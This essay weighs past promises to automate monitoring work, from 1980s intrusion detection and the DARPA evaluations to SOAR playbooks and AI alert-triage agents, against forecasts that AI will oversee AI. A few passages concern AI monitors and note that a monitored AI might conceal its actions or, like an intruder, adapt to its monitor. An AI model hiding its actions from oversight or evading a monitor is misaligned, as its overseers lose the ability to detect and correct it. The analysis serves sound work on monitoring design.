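# What past promises to automate monitoring work say about forecasts of AI overseeing AI

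## Monitoring work, hype cycles and how a past record can inform a forecast

Monitoring work means examining a stream of events, images or records to find the few that need action, and deciding what to do about them. Security analysts monitor network traffic, radiologists read scans, and bank staff check payments. For about forty years, researchers and vendors have forecast that software would take over much of this work, sometimes by a stated date. In 2016, for example, the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton expected software to read scans better than radiologists within five years, or perhaps ten.

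People now make similar forecasts about AI itself. AI agents, systems that carry out tasks such as writing code with little supervision, can produce more activity than people have time to read. One remedy is the AI monitor, an AI system that reads the actions, outputs or reasoning of another AI system and flags problems. When someone says that AI will take over the monitoring of AI by a given year, what we can conclude from similar past promises depends a good deal on which part of the work the speaker means and what would count as taking it over.

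### The parts of the work

When a bank monitors card payments, a person or a machine first has to detect the unusual ones. Triage then sorts the flagged payments into those to dismiss, investigate or act on. Investigating means gathering facts that are not in the payment record, for instance by telephoning the cardholder. Deciding means choosing what to do, such as blocking the card. Some person or organisation also has to answer for the decision to the customer, a regulator or a court if it turns out to be wrong.

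Software takes over these parts at different paces. Detecting is repetitive, and a developer can measure it on old records whose outcomes are known. Investigating often needs a phone call, an older scan or a colleague's memory of why a strange-looking server exists. Law and contract determine who answers for the decision, so a better detector changes that little. A better detector can even add to the rest of the job, because every extra flag needs triage. Evidence that software detects well therefore supports a forecast about detecting, but a forecast that "AI will do the monitoring" needs further evidence.

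### Why rare trouble is hard to watch for

Most of what passes a monitor is harmless, and this does more to shape the work than any feature of the software. Four quantities describe the problem. The base rate, b, is the share of all monitored items that are real trouble. Sensitivity, s, is the share of real trouble that the monitor flags. The false-alarm rate, f, is the share of harmless items that it flags. Precision is the share of flagged items that are real trouble, and it is what the person doing triage experiences all day. Bayes' theorem connects them:

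precision = (b × s) / (b × s + (1 − b) × f)

Suppose a million events pass in a month and 100 of them are real trouble. A monitor with 99% sensitivity and a 1% false-alarm rate flags 99 of the 100 real events, along with 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless ones. Its precision is 99 out of 10,098, or about 1%.

Even perfect sensitivity hardly helps, because precision is still about 1% when all 100 real events are flagged. Only a lower false-alarm rate would raise precision substantially. For half the flags to be real, false alarms have to fall to 99 out of 999,900, a rate of roughly 1 in 10,000. The table keeps the events and the sensitivity fixed and assumes, for illustration, that a person needs five minutes to triage each flag.

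| False-alarm rate | False alarms | Precision | Hours of triage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 9,999 | 1% | 842 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 9% | 92 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 100 | 50% | 17 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 10 | 91% | 9 |

A monitor with low precision can still be useful. The one in the example flags about ten thousand of a million events and misses a single real one. If people previously looked at every event, as radiologists look at every scan, the monitor would save them a great deal of work, provided they trust it enough to ignore the other 989,902. If nobody previously looked at the events, the same monitor creates 842 hours of new work. So a monitor's effect on staffing depends on what people did before it arrived, which accuracy figures don't measure.

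The arithmetic also explains why an accurate laboratory result can be misleading in the field. Developers often test on collections in which real trouble is common, since otherwise they would need millions of harmless examples to find a few hundred real ones. On a collection that is half real trouble, the monitor above has a precision of 99%. The same software has a precision of 1% in the field only because the base rate is lower there.

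An obvious way to reduce false alarms is to pass every flag to a second monitor and alert a person only when both agree. If the two monitors make mistakes independently, the joint false-alarm rate is 1% of 1%, or 1 in 10,000, and precision rises to roughly 50%, though about one more event is missed. But if the second monitor also flags half of the harmless events the first one flagged, precision stays near 2%. Anyone who proposes stacking AI monitors built from similar models therefore has to show how much the monitors' errors overlap.

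These rates are also hard to measure. Measuring them requires ground truth, meaning later, independent knowledge of whether an item was real trouble. To be 95% confident that a false-alarm rate is below 1 in 10,000, a tester needs about 30,000 harmless events in a row without a false alarm. Sensitivity is harder to measure because the missed cases are among the items that nobody examined. A missed tumour usually becomes apparent eventually, and a cardholder complains about a stolen payment. But a successful money launderer does not report the crime, and an AI system that had concealed its actions would not report them either.

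### What automation leaves to people

When software takes over part of a monitoring job, the work left to people changes. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), an article about industrial plants and aircraft. She observed that designers automate what they know how to automate and leave the operator the rest, which tends to be the hardest cases. The operator also has to take control when the automatic system fails. But skill fades without use, so an operator who has spent months watching a machine run smoothly is out of practice when an abnormal situation calls for more skill than usual. She also concluded that the most reliable systems may need the largest investment in training, since their operators get the least practice.

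Bainbridge also doubted that people can monitor automated systems. Research on vigilance had already found that even a motivated person cannot pay effective attention to a display where almost nothing happens for much more than half an hour. Engineers address this with an automatic alarm, but she asked who would notice if the alarm stopped working. Much the same question applies to forecasts that AI will monitor AI systems.

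A related problem is automation bias, the tendency of people to accept a machine's output and check less. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick tested it in *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999) with a simulated flight task. Some participants had a very reliable but imperfect automated aid, and others had only the instruments. Participants without the aid did better at monitoring. Those with it missed events when it failed to prompt them, and sometimes followed its advice when it contradicted instruments they knew to be accurate. The accuracy of a person and a machine together therefore has to be measured directly, because it can't be found by adding up their separate scores. Likewise, how much protection a system gets from having a human review every flag depends on whether the human still checks.

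### Six stages of delivery

"Automated" has many meanings, so two people may disagree about whether the same product fulfilled a promise to automate work. Dividing delivery into six stages makes the promise specific enough to score. The right-hand column gives an example claim for each stage, using an imaginary product that reads medical scans. Each claim can be true even if the product has not reached the next stage.

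| Stage | A claim that can be true here and false at the next stage |
|---|---|
| Works in tests | "It finds 99% of tumours in our archive," yet it misses many on another hospital's scanners. |
| Works in the field | "It does as well in our clinic as in the archive," yet few other clinics buy it. |
| Is widely adopted | "Most clinics run it," yet doctors spend as long on each scan as before. |
| Cuts human hours per item | "Doctors need half the time per scan," yet clinics now take three times as many scans. |
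| Cuts total human hours | "The department spends fewer hours on reading," yet a doctor still decides on every scan. |
| Removes the human from the decision | "No person looks at the scans that the software clears." |

Forecasts easily confuse hours per item with total hours. If N items arrive, people review a share r of them at h hours each, and maintaining the system takes M hours, then total human hours are N × r × h + M. With r unchanged, halving h while N triples raises the first term by half. Easier monitoring encourages people to monitor more, and there is no natural limit to the number of AI actions they might want to check.

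Products do not always go through the stages in this order. A spam filter discards a lot of mail without a person reviewing the decision, whether or not it reduces the total hours a company's security staff spend on email. Software can also reach the last stage for most items, the easy ones, and never come close to it for the rest. A score therefore has to include the share of items it covers.

### The hype cycle and how it has fared in tests

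Much of the vocabulary people use to discuss whether a technology is "just hype" comes from Gartner, a firm that sells research and advice to corporate buyers of technology. Its hype cycle is a pattern in which expectations of a technology peak, collapse and then settle at a useful level. Gartner introduced the curve in 1995, and *Understanding Gartner's Hype Cycles*, by its analysts Linden and Fenn (2003), explains it in full. The curve plots a technology's visibility against its maturity.

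A technology trigger, such as a breakthrough or a public demonstration, starts the publicity, usually when only laboratory prototypes exist. Coverage climbs to the peak of inflated expectations, when almost nobody has adopted the technology and the products are mostly poor. In the trough of disillusionment, early trials fail in public, the press loses interest, and weak vendors close or merge. On the slope of enlightenment, second- and third-generation products appear and buyers learn what the technology is good for. Adoption at the start of this stage is often well under 5%. The plateau of productivity begins when roughly 30% of the target audience has adopted the technology. According to Linden and Fenn, a technology normally takes five to eight years to go through these stages.

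They also listed many exceptions. "Fast-track" technologies such as text messaging mature in two to four years and skip the peak and the trough. "Long-fuse" technologies take one or two decades. "Phoenix" technologies repeat the cycle, and artificial intelligence was one of their examples. "Ghosts" work but find too few users. Others go extinct before the plateau, or shrink to a niche, as expert systems did after the 1980s. Very few outcomes could count against the curve, because the exceptions include technologies that skip the peak, repeat it or die out.

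Researchers have nevertheless tried to test it. Steinert and Leifer (2010), in *Scrutinizing Gartner's hype cycle approach*, tracked 46 technologies in Gartner's charts for the energy and utility sector from 2003 to 2009. For three of them (tidal power, solar cells and a way of generating electricity from gasified coal), they compared the charts with counts of news articles and internet searches. They strongly criticized the method and urged Gartner to base it on a mathematical model.

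Scholars usually cite a later review, *The hype cycle model*, in which Dedehayir and Steinert (2016) searched Gartner's own technology databases for evidence that hype cycles occur and reported mismatches between the model and Gartner's reports. They proposed looking for peaks, disappointments and recoveries within established models of technology life cycles, without necessarily keeping Gartner's curve, and did not conclude that hype is imaginary. Their review shares an author with the 2010 paper and uses the same 46 technologies and three cases, so the two papers count as one test. Three cases from one sector are enough to cast doubt on a universal pattern but far too few to estimate how often the pattern holds.

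On the other side, *Hype and Adoption of Generative Artificial Intelligence Applications* (2025) credits a study of 151 technologies with showing that most of them pass through all five phases. That study, *Picking the ICT technology winners* by Kaivo-Oja, Lauraéus and Knudsen, computed six indices from Gartner's charts for 2008 to 2017. But Gartner's analysts place each technology by consensus on a curve that is already drawn, and Linden and Fenn wrote that in the early phases the amount of hype guides the placement more than maturity does. These placements can show that analysts move technologies along the curve, but outside measurements like the news and search counts are needed to tell whether the technologies themselves moved that way.

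A more damaging objection is that many technologies drop out of view. *8 Lessons from 20 Years of Hype Cycles* (2016), by the venture capitalist Michael Mullany, reviews two decades of the charts. On the first, from 1995, Mullany found object-oriented programming, which became ubiquitous, alongside "emergent computing", which vanished from public consciousness, and speech recognition, which looked nearly finished but needed decades more. His lessons, as summarised in the blog post *Worth Reading* (2020), include that many technologies die and that major ones went unnoticed even while they were becoming mainstream. The technology writer David Gerard gives the example of smartphones, which appeared on the slope of enlightenment in 2006 without having appeared earlier at the peak. He also quotes Mullany's judgement that "the median technology doesn't obey the Hype Cycle".

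The distortion can be strong. Suppose 100 technologies fall into the trough and 30 climb out. An observer who asks which of the technologies in use today once disappointed people finds only the 30 that recovered, and concludes that disappointment precedes success. But a technology in the trough had a 30% chance of recovery. A speaker in Gartner's *Understanding the Hype Cycle* acknowledges that a technology sometimes reaches the trough and never comes out, but the chart doesn't show how often this happens. Gerard complains that promoters of failing products, especially blockchain ventures, point to the trough as if it guaranteed recovery.

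More recent work has not made the curve a reliable forecasting tool. Badenhorst, Mashabane and colleagues (2025), in *Does Gartner's Hype Cycle Theory Match Practice?*, reviewed the literature and found flawed methods, weak information gathering and oversimplification, along with some benefits. They called for an empirically tested mathematical version, much as Steinert and Leifer had fifteen years earlier. *Modeling Hype*, a 2026 conference paper, goes some way towards one. In its simulation, expectations respond to performance, media attention amplifies them, and adoption funds further improvement. These feedbacks produce an overshoot, a slump and a recovery without the shape being built in. But the depth and timing of the slump vary strongly with how responsive the media are and how fast the technology improves, and the modellers have yet to calibrate the simulation with industry evidence.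 A market could therefore plausibly follow the pattern under some conditions, but a forecaster would have to measure those conditions first.

The part of the hype cycle that survives criticism is close to the observation it grew from. Gerard traces it to a 1992 article by Howard Fosdick, who noted that publicity for a technology peaks well before the technology is useful to the people who must run it. Fosdick did not assume that usefulness would follow. Read that way, the curve is a fair warning against treating heavy coverage as strong evidence that products work, or a bad year as strong evidence of a dead end. It does not give a date or a probability for recovery, and Linden and Fenn themselves called it an educational tool and recommended other methods for ranking technologies.

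The hype cycle also stops too early to answer the question of monitoring. Its plateau begins at about 30% adoption, somewhere around "widely adopted" on the six-stage scale, and the curve doesn't show how many hours people work or who decides. Gartner (2026) reported that 17% of organisations had deployed AI agents and that more than 60% expected to do so within two years, but predicted that companies would cancel over 40% of agent projects by the end of 2027. It described the market for AI observability, meaning tools that record what AI systems do and detect their silent failures, as immature and fragmented. Even if all these figures prove right, they won't show whether people spend more or fewer hours watching AI systems.

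### From past cases to a forecast

A better way to use history is to count how similar past cases turned out. In reference-class forecasting, the forecaster does this before considering what is special about the new case. The reference class is the set of past cases similar enough to the new one for their outcomes to inform the forecast. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who developed the idea with Amos Tversky, liked to illustrate it with a failure of his own. He was on a team writing a school textbook that took eight years to finish, though the members had guessed 18 to 30 months. One of them knew of other such teams but did not connect that knowledge with his own estimate until Kahneman asked how those teams had fared. He then recalled that about 40% had never finished and that the rest had taken seven to ten years.

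For monitoring, the relevant cases are earlier promises that software would take over the work. Scoring a promise requires a stage and a date, so "AI will read mammograms" would have to become something like "By 2010 software will cut the hours that radiologists spend on each mammogram." The share of past promises that reached their stage on time gives a starting probability, which forecasters can raise or lower based on the particulars of the new case.

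The method's worst weakness is the choice of cases, because whoever chooses the class can determine the result. The survivorship problem also returns in a new form, since spectacular failures and successes are easier to remember than products that did half of what their makers had promised. The class should also include forecasts that software would never manage some task, or it will measure only one kind of error. The numbers are small too. If none of five promises came true on time, the chance that a sixth will is low, but five cases cannot show that it is zero.

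How similar a past case is to AI overseeing AI is also a matter of judgement, because the older cases share its relevant features to different degrees. Intruders and fraudsters, unlike tumours, study the software that looks for them, and an AI system that could recognise its monitor might behave more like an intruder. In that respect, the closest precedent is the attempt to detect break-ins on computer networks, which is also one of the oldest.

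## Network intrusion detection, 1987 to 2005

An intrusion detection system is a program that reads records of what happens on a computer or network and raises an alarm when it finds signs of a break-in. The records may be copies of network traffic or the audit log that an operating system keeps of its users' actions. In its original form, the program only raises the alarm, and a member of staff decides how to respond.

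Signature detection compares activity with a list of patterns that known attacks leave behind, such as a specific string of characters sent to a mail server. It can't find an attack that nobody has described yet, and someone has to keep the list up to date. Anomaly detection learns what is normal for a user or a machine and flags departures from it. That could in principle catch a new attack, or an employee misusing legitimate access. But unusual behaviour is often innocent, and a patient intruder can gradually train the program to treat an intrusion as normal.

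### Denning's model

Dorothy Denning, then at the research institute SRI International, set out the anomaly approach in *An Intrusion-Detection Model* (1987). She hypothesized that break-ins would show up in audit records as abnormal use. For example, someone with a stolen password might log in at odd hours and browse directories, while the account's real owner mostly edits files.

In Denning's model, the program keeps statistical profiles of how each user normally behaves, such as how often they log in and how long they stay. It compares new activity with the profile and reports values too far from the past average. One of the proposed tests flags anything more than d standard deviations from the mean. Denning noted that at most 1/d² of values can lie that far out, which is about 6% when d is 4. The rate in real data is usually far below this maximum, but even a rate a hundred times lower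 would produce 625 false alarms in a million checks.

Denning's model was appealing because it didn't depend on a particular operating system, security flaw or type of attack. A program built on it would not need information about how an intruder got in, so it might detect new kinds of attack in real time. Denning gave no date for such a program and listed as an open question whether the approach would detect intrusions.

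### The DARPA evaluations

For the next decade, researchers mostly tested their own systems on a few attacks. In 1998 DARPA, the US military's research agency, paid Lincoln Laboratory at MIT to run a common test. *Evaluating Intrusion Detection Systems*, by Lippmann, Fried and colleagues, describes the artificial network built to resemble a small Air Force base. Software imitated hundreds of secretaries, programmers and managers sending mail and browsing the web. Six research groups tuned their systems on seven weeks of traffic with the attacks labelled, then searched two more weeks of traffic containing 120 unlabelled attacks.

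The best research system found about 75% of the attacks on the test network with fewer than two false alarms a day. Experience with a commercial product that searched for suspicious keywords suggested that using it to detect attacks well would result in thousands of false alarms a day at each site. Lippmann and colleagues considered a system almost unusable once false alarms ran into the hundreds. In slides for a talk, Lippmann (1999) gave the goal as cutting false alarms by two to three orders of magnitude, and the research systems seemed to have achieved this on the test network.

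The systems did much worse on unfamiliar attacks. At ten false alarms a day, the best systems detected between 63% and 93% of the attacks that resembled those in the training data, depending on the category. They detected under 25% of the new attacks in two categories, those that disable a service and those that give an outsider access to a machine. Almost every system missed an attack that sent one user roughly 10,000 identical emails within a few seconds.

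*Analysis and Results of the 1999 DARPA Off-Line Intrusion Detection Evaluation* (Lippmann, Haines and colleagues, 2000) describes the evaluation's second round, which was designed around new attacks. The best systems detected 72% of the old attacks that were not concealed and 19% of the new ones. None of the 18 systems detected any instance of ten of the 58 attack types. Attackers could also hide an old technique by slowing it down, because many rules reacted only to rapid network scans. A rule sensitive enough to catch slow scans would have raised more false alarms.

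Denning's approach did have one clear success, in the 1998 test. An anomaly detector that analysed event sequences on one type of machine found all 22 attacks in which an ordinary user gained administrator privileges, with slightly more than ten false alarms a day.

### Whether the traffic was realistic

The accuracy of the false-alarm figures depended on how realistic the artificial traffic was. In *Testing Intrusion Detection Systems*, McHugh objected that Lincoln Laboratory had published very little evidence that this traffic resembled what it had recorded at Air Force bases, so systems tuned on it might create unrealistic expectations. Lippmann and colleagues themselves warned that the 1999 false-alarm rates might not hold on a working network.

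Mahoney and Chan (2003), in *An Analysis of the 1999 DARPA/Lincoln Laboratory Evaluation Data*, showed how serious the problem with the data was by building a detector that "could not possibly work". For each packet that opened a connection, the detector checked a single byte and raised an alarm if its value had not appeared in the training data. The best version, which read one quarter of the sender's network address, detected 79 of 177 attacks with 43 false alarms, a result competitive with the leading systems of 1999. It detected no attacks when Mahoney and Chan mixed in real traffic from a university server.

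The artificial traffic in the study contained connections from only 29 outside addresses, while the university server had received connections from 24,924. A new address therefore strongly suggested an attack in the test, even though new addresses were routine on the real network. Real traffic also contained many harmless oddities, such as web requests that spelled "Connection" with three n's.

This undermines the false-alarm figures more than the finding about new attacks, because tidy traffic should have made new attacks easier to detect, and the systems still missed most of them.

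### Axelsson's calculation

Even the false-alarm rates in the tests might have been too high to be useful. Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000) applied the precision formula to a small site with a couple of dozen users. He assumed a million audit records and two attempted intrusions a day, with each intrusion affecting ten records. Grouping the records in tens gives 100,000 events a day, so the base rate of intrusions is 2 in 100,000.

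With perfect sensitivity and a false-alarm rate of 1 in 100,000, the site would have one false alarm a day, and about two-thirds of its alarms would be real. Lowering sensitivity to a more realistic 70% would reduce that share only to 58%. But with a false-alarm rate of 1 in 1,000, which sounds excellent, the site would have 100 false alarms a day for at most two real ones, so only about 2% of its alarms would be real.

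Axelsson assumed his site had one security officer, who probably had other duties. Even with time to check every alarm, the officer might learn to ignore them because nearly all would be false. Nobody had run experiments on this with intrusion alarms, so Axelsson relied on studies of operators in places such as power stations, paper mills and large ships. These suggested that most people stop trusting an alarm well before half of its warnings are false. He also cited an old rule from physical security that a burglar should tackle an alarm during working hours, when the guards are used to false alarms. This problem is the reverse of automation bias, because people trust the machine too little to act when it is right.

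Several of the systems Axelsson compared had false-alarm rates ten to a thousand times higher than his requirement. The best signature systems came close to meeting it in tests, though he doubted the results would generalise. He also stressed that nobody had proved the requirement impossible to meet.

The result depends heavily on what counts as an event, a difficulty Axelsson acknowledged. Suppose the program instead classified each user's activity once a day. Two intrusions among 24 users would make the base rate about 8%. If the program caught every intrusion and had a false-alarm rate of 1%, about 90% of its alarms would be correct. But a daily alarm would come too late to stop an attack that takes minutes, and the officer would still have to search a day's records to find what caused it.

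### Why machine learning stayed in the laboratory

Researchers kept publishing anomaly detectors with impressive test results, but few organisations used them. Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson, who both worked on the network monitor Bro, explained why in *Outside the Closed World* (2010). Machine learning is good at recognising more of what it has already seen. A spam filter, for example, learns from many examples of both spam and ordinary mail. An anomaly detector usually has examples only of normal traffic and has to treat everything else as suspicious. This works only if the examples cover nearly all normal traffic, and network traffic varies too much for that, even from one hour to the next.

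Mistakes were also more harmful than in the fields where machine learning had succeeded. A shop loses little by recommending the wrong book, but a false alarm takes up an analyst's time and a missed intrusion can do great damage. An anomaly detector only flags unusual activity, so the analyst must still determine whether it is an attack. The answer may depend on local policy, since file sharing that is normal at a university may be forbidden in a company.

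Sommer and Paxson advised researchers to choose a narrow, well-defined target and to find out why a detector works before trusting its score, rather than to give up on machine learning for the task. The successful anomaly detector of 1998 had such a target. The one-byte detector shows why the second step matters, because it scored well for a reason unrelated to attacks.

### Gartner declares a market failure

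Companies bought intrusion detection systems despite the false alarms. In an annual survey by the Computer Security Institute and the FBI, the share of organisations that had bought one rose from 43% in 1998 to 73% in 2002. On 11 June 2003, Gartner issued a press release calling the systems a "market failure". *Gartner: Intrusion Detection Systems a Bust* (Bekker, 2003) reported that the firm said they would be obsolete by 2005 and advised companies to spend their money on good firewalls, which filter the traffic entering and leaving a network. Gartner complained of false alarms, missed attacks, the burden of constant monitoring, the effort of responding to incidents, and the systems' inability to keep up with traffic faster than 600 megabits per second.

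Richard Stiennon, the Gartner analyst behind the forecast, expected firewalls to inspect the contents of traffic and block attacks. He also expected companies to encrypt their data, control access more strictly and continually fix weaknesses. "Imagine a world where there are no intrusions," he told Hulme (2003) in *Gartner: Intrusion Detection On The Way Out*. In that world, he thought, intrusion detection would have little to report.

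The press release accompanied a hype cycle for security technologies that listed intrusion detection as "sliding into the trough" (Fisher, 2003, *IDS: What Lies Ahead?*). That placement was strange because Linden and Fenn put the start of the plateau, a later stage, at roughly 30% adoption, and the survey figure was more than twice that. The organisations surveyed may not have been typical, but a difference that large suggests that the chart reflected disappointment with the technology more than how widely it was used.

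The vendors reacted angrily. Martin Roesch, the founder of Sourcefire and inventor of the open-source detector Snort, told Fisher that Gartner wanted to remove a layer of defence and wrongly assumed that the technology could not improve. Tim McCormick of Internet Security Systems said companies would still need a wide view of their traffic, like that from a security camera, though he agreed that detection and firewalls would converge. Andre Yee, the head of another vendor, NFR Security, responded by predicting "the demise of current generation industry analysts by 2005" because of their "excessive false positives".

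These companies had a commercial interest in their argument, but Pete Lindstrom, an analyst at Spire Security, made a similar one. He told Hulme that intrusions would continue as long as attackers invented techniques, companies misconfigured their systems and new technology brought new weaknesses. Relying on firewalls alone, he said, was like installing speed bumps and assuming that everyone now drives slowly.

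By September, Gartner had refined its position. Its analysts wrote, in an article quoted by the TaoSecurity Blog, that companies "should continue to detect intrusions" but should not invest in stand-alone network systems. They predicted that mature "next-generation firewalls" would ship in 2005 and that most large organisations would use them for intrusion detection by 2006. In the meantime, companies could buy software to condense the alarms or pay an outside firm to watch them. The blog's author objected that stand-alone detectors would also have improved by then.

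A year after the press release, *IDS and Gartner* (Sterlicchi, 2004) reported that vendors were working hard to reduce false alarms. But customers hesitated to let products block traffic automatically. A manager at the security company Symantec described large banks that feared interrupting "a million dollar second of processing". NFR planned a product that would block known threats and leave uncertain cases to an analyst.

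Their hesitation points to the main weakness in Gartner's argument. A firewall has to detect an attack to block it, and its false alarms stop legitimate business as well as wasting an analyst's time. Firewalls therefore needed a lower false-alarm rate than the intrusion detection systems they were meant to replace.

### Scoring the two forecasts

The table gives scores for automatic detection as of about 2005. It has separate columns for signature and anomaly detection because most of the commercial success came from signatures, while the larger promise, to find new attacks, depended on anomaly detection.

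| Stage | Signature detection | Anomaly detection |
|---|---|---|
| Works in tests | Yes for known attacks, poorly for new ones | On some narrow targets |
| Works in the field | Partly, with tuning and many false alarms | Rarely |
| Is widely adopted | Yes | No |
| Cuts human hours per item | Not shown | Not shown |
| Cuts total human hours | No, it added triage | No |
| Removes the human from the decision | Only where companies allowed automatic blocking | No |

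The lower rows look poor partly because there was little human work to replace, since nobody at Axelsson's site could have read a million records a day.

Gartner's central claim in June 2003, that intrusion detection would be obsolete by 2005, was wrong. In December 2004 the payment card companies issued a security standard that required businesses handling card data to use intrusion detection or prevention systems. In 2013 Cisco bought Sourcefire, which sold such systems, for about $2.7 billion.

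In the September version, Gartner correctly predicted that detection would move into firewalls, but expected this much too soon. In 2009 it estimated that next-generation firewalls protected less than 1% of internet connections. The firm had also described the faults of the existing products accurately, but it wrongly inferred from them that the need for detection would soon disappear.

Taken literally, the forecast made when expectations were low was less accurate than the hopes it dismissed, since signature detection had at least become a standard tool. One episode isn't enough to show that pessimistic forecasts are generally as unreliable as optimistic ones. But anyone reading the press release in June 2003 could have seen that adoption was still rising, attackers had no reason to stop, and the recommended firewalls would have to solve the same detection problem.

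## Security operations centres, 2015 to 2026

Intrusion detection left companies with a stream of alarms that somebody had to read. The team that reads them is called a security operations centre. It also reads alerts from software on laptops and servers, and emails that employees report as suspicious. Some companies run their own centre and others pay an outside firm. The SANS Institute, which trains security staff, surveys these teams every year. *SANS SOC Survey 2025* (Crowley, 2025) reported that 79% worked around the clock and that the most common team size was two to ten people.

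Vendors have twice promised to automate much of the work in security operations centres, first with scripts and then with AI agents. The buyers and alerts were of the same kinds both times, so the two promises are unusually comparable.

### One alert from arrival to closure

Suppose an employee's account logs in to the mail server seven times in three minutes. A detection rule matches the log entries and adds an alert to the queue in the centre's SIEM (security information and event management system), a searchable store of records from across the company. A first-tier analyst checks who owns the account, where the logins came from, whether failed attempts preceded them, and whether the same thing happens every day. The analyst then closes the alert or escalates it to a more experienced colleague.

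The example is from Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues' *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026). All seven logins succeeded and came from one address inside the company, as happens when a mail program keeps reconnecting, so the right decision was to close the alert. If the logins had come from another country after dozens of failures, the case would have continued. A second analyst would reconstruct what the account had done and call its owner. Someone with authority over the system would decide whether to disable the account. Disabling it would stop an intruder but also stop the employee from working. IT staff would reset the password and look for damage. The analyst would then write up the case and close it, and an engineer might adjust the rule.

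The first-tier decision matters most for safety, because nobody may look at a wrongly closed alert again. The first tier also handles the most alerts. CIO Dive reported on a survey of 649 practitioners that the Ponemon Institute ran for Crogl, a vendor of AI agents. Their organisations received an average of 4,330 alerts a day and investigated 37% of them. At an illustrative ten minutes each, investigating all 4,330 would take 722 hours a day, or about 90 people working eight-hour shifts.

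Since nobody was investigating the other 63%, software that did so could make a company much safer without saving an hour of work.

### Scripted playbooks

Gartner coined the term SOAR, for security orchestration, automation and response, about ten years ago, according to TechTarget's *Is SOAR dead or alive?*. Orchestration means connecting a company's security products so one program can query and control them all. Automation means running a playbook, a script for handling one type of alert. Response is the action at the end, such as blocking an address or opening a ticket for an analyst.

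A playbook for a reported email might extract the links and attachments, send them to a service that tests them for malicious code, and look up the sender. It then deletes every copy of the email from the company's mailboxes if the test finds malicious code, closes the report if it finds none, and passes unclear cases to a person. Gartner's *Market Guide for Security Orchestration, Automation and Response Solutions* (Lawson and Shoard, 2023) described handling reported emails as an early favourite for automation, because staff repeat the same steps dozens to hundreds of times a day.

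The main promise was to get more out of scarce analysts. Palo Alto Networks' *Cortex XSOAR Ranked #1 for SOC Automation* claimed that the product had raised productivity in the company's own centre by the equivalent of 14 full-time employees. That is a vendor's estimate of work done, and it does not show whether the centre employed fewer people. Many buyers hoped to avoid hiring or to cut staff, but Lawson and Shoard told them this was the wrong aim.

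A playbook is a computer program, so someone has to foresee each branch, write it, test it, and repair it when a connected product changes. Kevin Schmidt, a Gartner analyst, told TechTarget that the connections were "sometimes very brittle" and became harder to maintain when the people who understood them left. The head of one SOAR vendor said that customers needed staff who knew incident response, attackers' methods and security operations, and that few people could turn that knowledge into rules.

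Around 2020, vendors introduced versions of their automation tools that required little or no programming. These renewed interest, partly because they worked well in demonstrations. But a consultant who installed them found that some clients did not understand their own procedures well enough to automate them, a problem that reducing the programming can't solve.

In 2023, Lawson and Shoard found that customers were still using SOAR for a fairly small number of tasks. They wrote that the "autonomous SOC", a centre that runs itself, "remains elusive". Schmidt (2024) concluded in *SOAR* that most organisations were not running a dedicated tool, and that attempts to automate a whole workflow failed more often than attempts to automate single tasks. In the formula for total human hours, playbooks cut the time per item for a few common alerts but added maintenance hours. That is worthwhile for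 a large centre with many identical alerts, but not for a team of five.

### "Obsolete before plateau"

In 2024, Gartner predicted that SOAR would become obsolete before reaching the plateau of productivity, the worst rating on its hype cycle. According to D3 Security's *Is SOAR Obsolete?*, Gartner also cut its rating of the technology's benefit from high to moderate. In June 2025, Laske, Shetty and Matchett (2025) removed SOAR from Gartner's chart for IT service management in *Hype Cycle for ITSM, 2025*, citing "obsolescence before plateau".

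Companies selling a replacement publicised Gartner's verdict. Wu (2024) used it in *Gartner Says SOAR Is Out* to introduce the AI agents of his company, Dropzone AI. Another vendor, Torq, did much the same in *Gartner Says “SOAR Is Obsolete” in ITSM Hype Cycle*, but also quoted Gartner's substantive complaint that SOAR needs continuing development work and that buyers struggle to justify the expense.

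Defenders of SOAR replied that its function had survived. Automatic playbooks had become a feature of SIEMs and other security products, often because a larger company bought a SOAR vendor, as Google Cloud did with Siemplify in 2022. Lawson and Shoard had already observed that firms which detect and respond to attacks for paying customers all used SOAR or built something like it. D3 Security, which sells SOAR software, argued that the software for running playbooks was sound and that the failure was in writing them. The consultant who spoke to TechTarget said his most successful clients earned a fivefold return.

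Gartner's verdict on SOAR is accurate for the stand-alone product, but its defenders are right that the function survived in other products. Gartner's 2003 forecast about intrusion detection is hard to judge for the same reason, since detection also moved into other products. Still, SOAR never left the trough of disillusionment on Gartner's own chart, which is evidence against treating the trough as a stage on the way to success.

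### Agents that choose their own steps

An AI agent for alert triage is a large language model that can search the company's records. It reads the alert, chooses a search, reads the results and chooses another, until it produces a verdict with reasons. Nobody has to write a playbook for each type of alert. In the login example, the agent could search for failed logins and then, depending on the result, look at what else the account had done.

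Vendors mostly advertise speed. Dropzone AI's *Hype Cycle for Security Operations, 2025* claims that its agent investigates every alert within three to ten minutes. Insight's *Talent Shortages and the AI Shift* claims a reduction in median investigation time from 30 minutes to under five. Neither figure measures the share of attacks that the agent misses, and a program could beat both times by closing every alert without investigating it.

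### Tests of accuracy

In October 2026, Tsegai and colleagues published a test that measures those misses. They replayed four days of recorded activity through a SIEM and gave AI agents 1,247 alerts, 225 of them from attacks. The agents had to find their own evidence and dismiss or escalate each alert. Five common agent designs, all using OpenAI's GPT-4.1, missed between 40% and 70% of the attack alerts.

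The agents' transcripts suggest a reason. The agents tended to treat an empty search result as grounds for closing the alert, although it shows only that one search found nothing. One design dismissed 98.6% of attack alerts when its searches had returned no records, against 30.3% when at least one search had returned something. Having an agent review its own answer made the results worse. In one design, the review corrected 16 wrong decisions but changed 79 right ones to wrong.

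Tsegai and colleagues then divided the job into three roles. One agent gathers evidence and proposes a verdict, another challenges the verdict without seeing the reasoning behind it, and a judge decides, requiring stronger evidence to close an alert than to escalate it. With the same model, this system missed 3.1% of attack alerts and escalated 18.4% of all alerts, at a cost of about 11 cents per alert. A poor result from one agent is therefore weak evidence of what the model could do in a better design.

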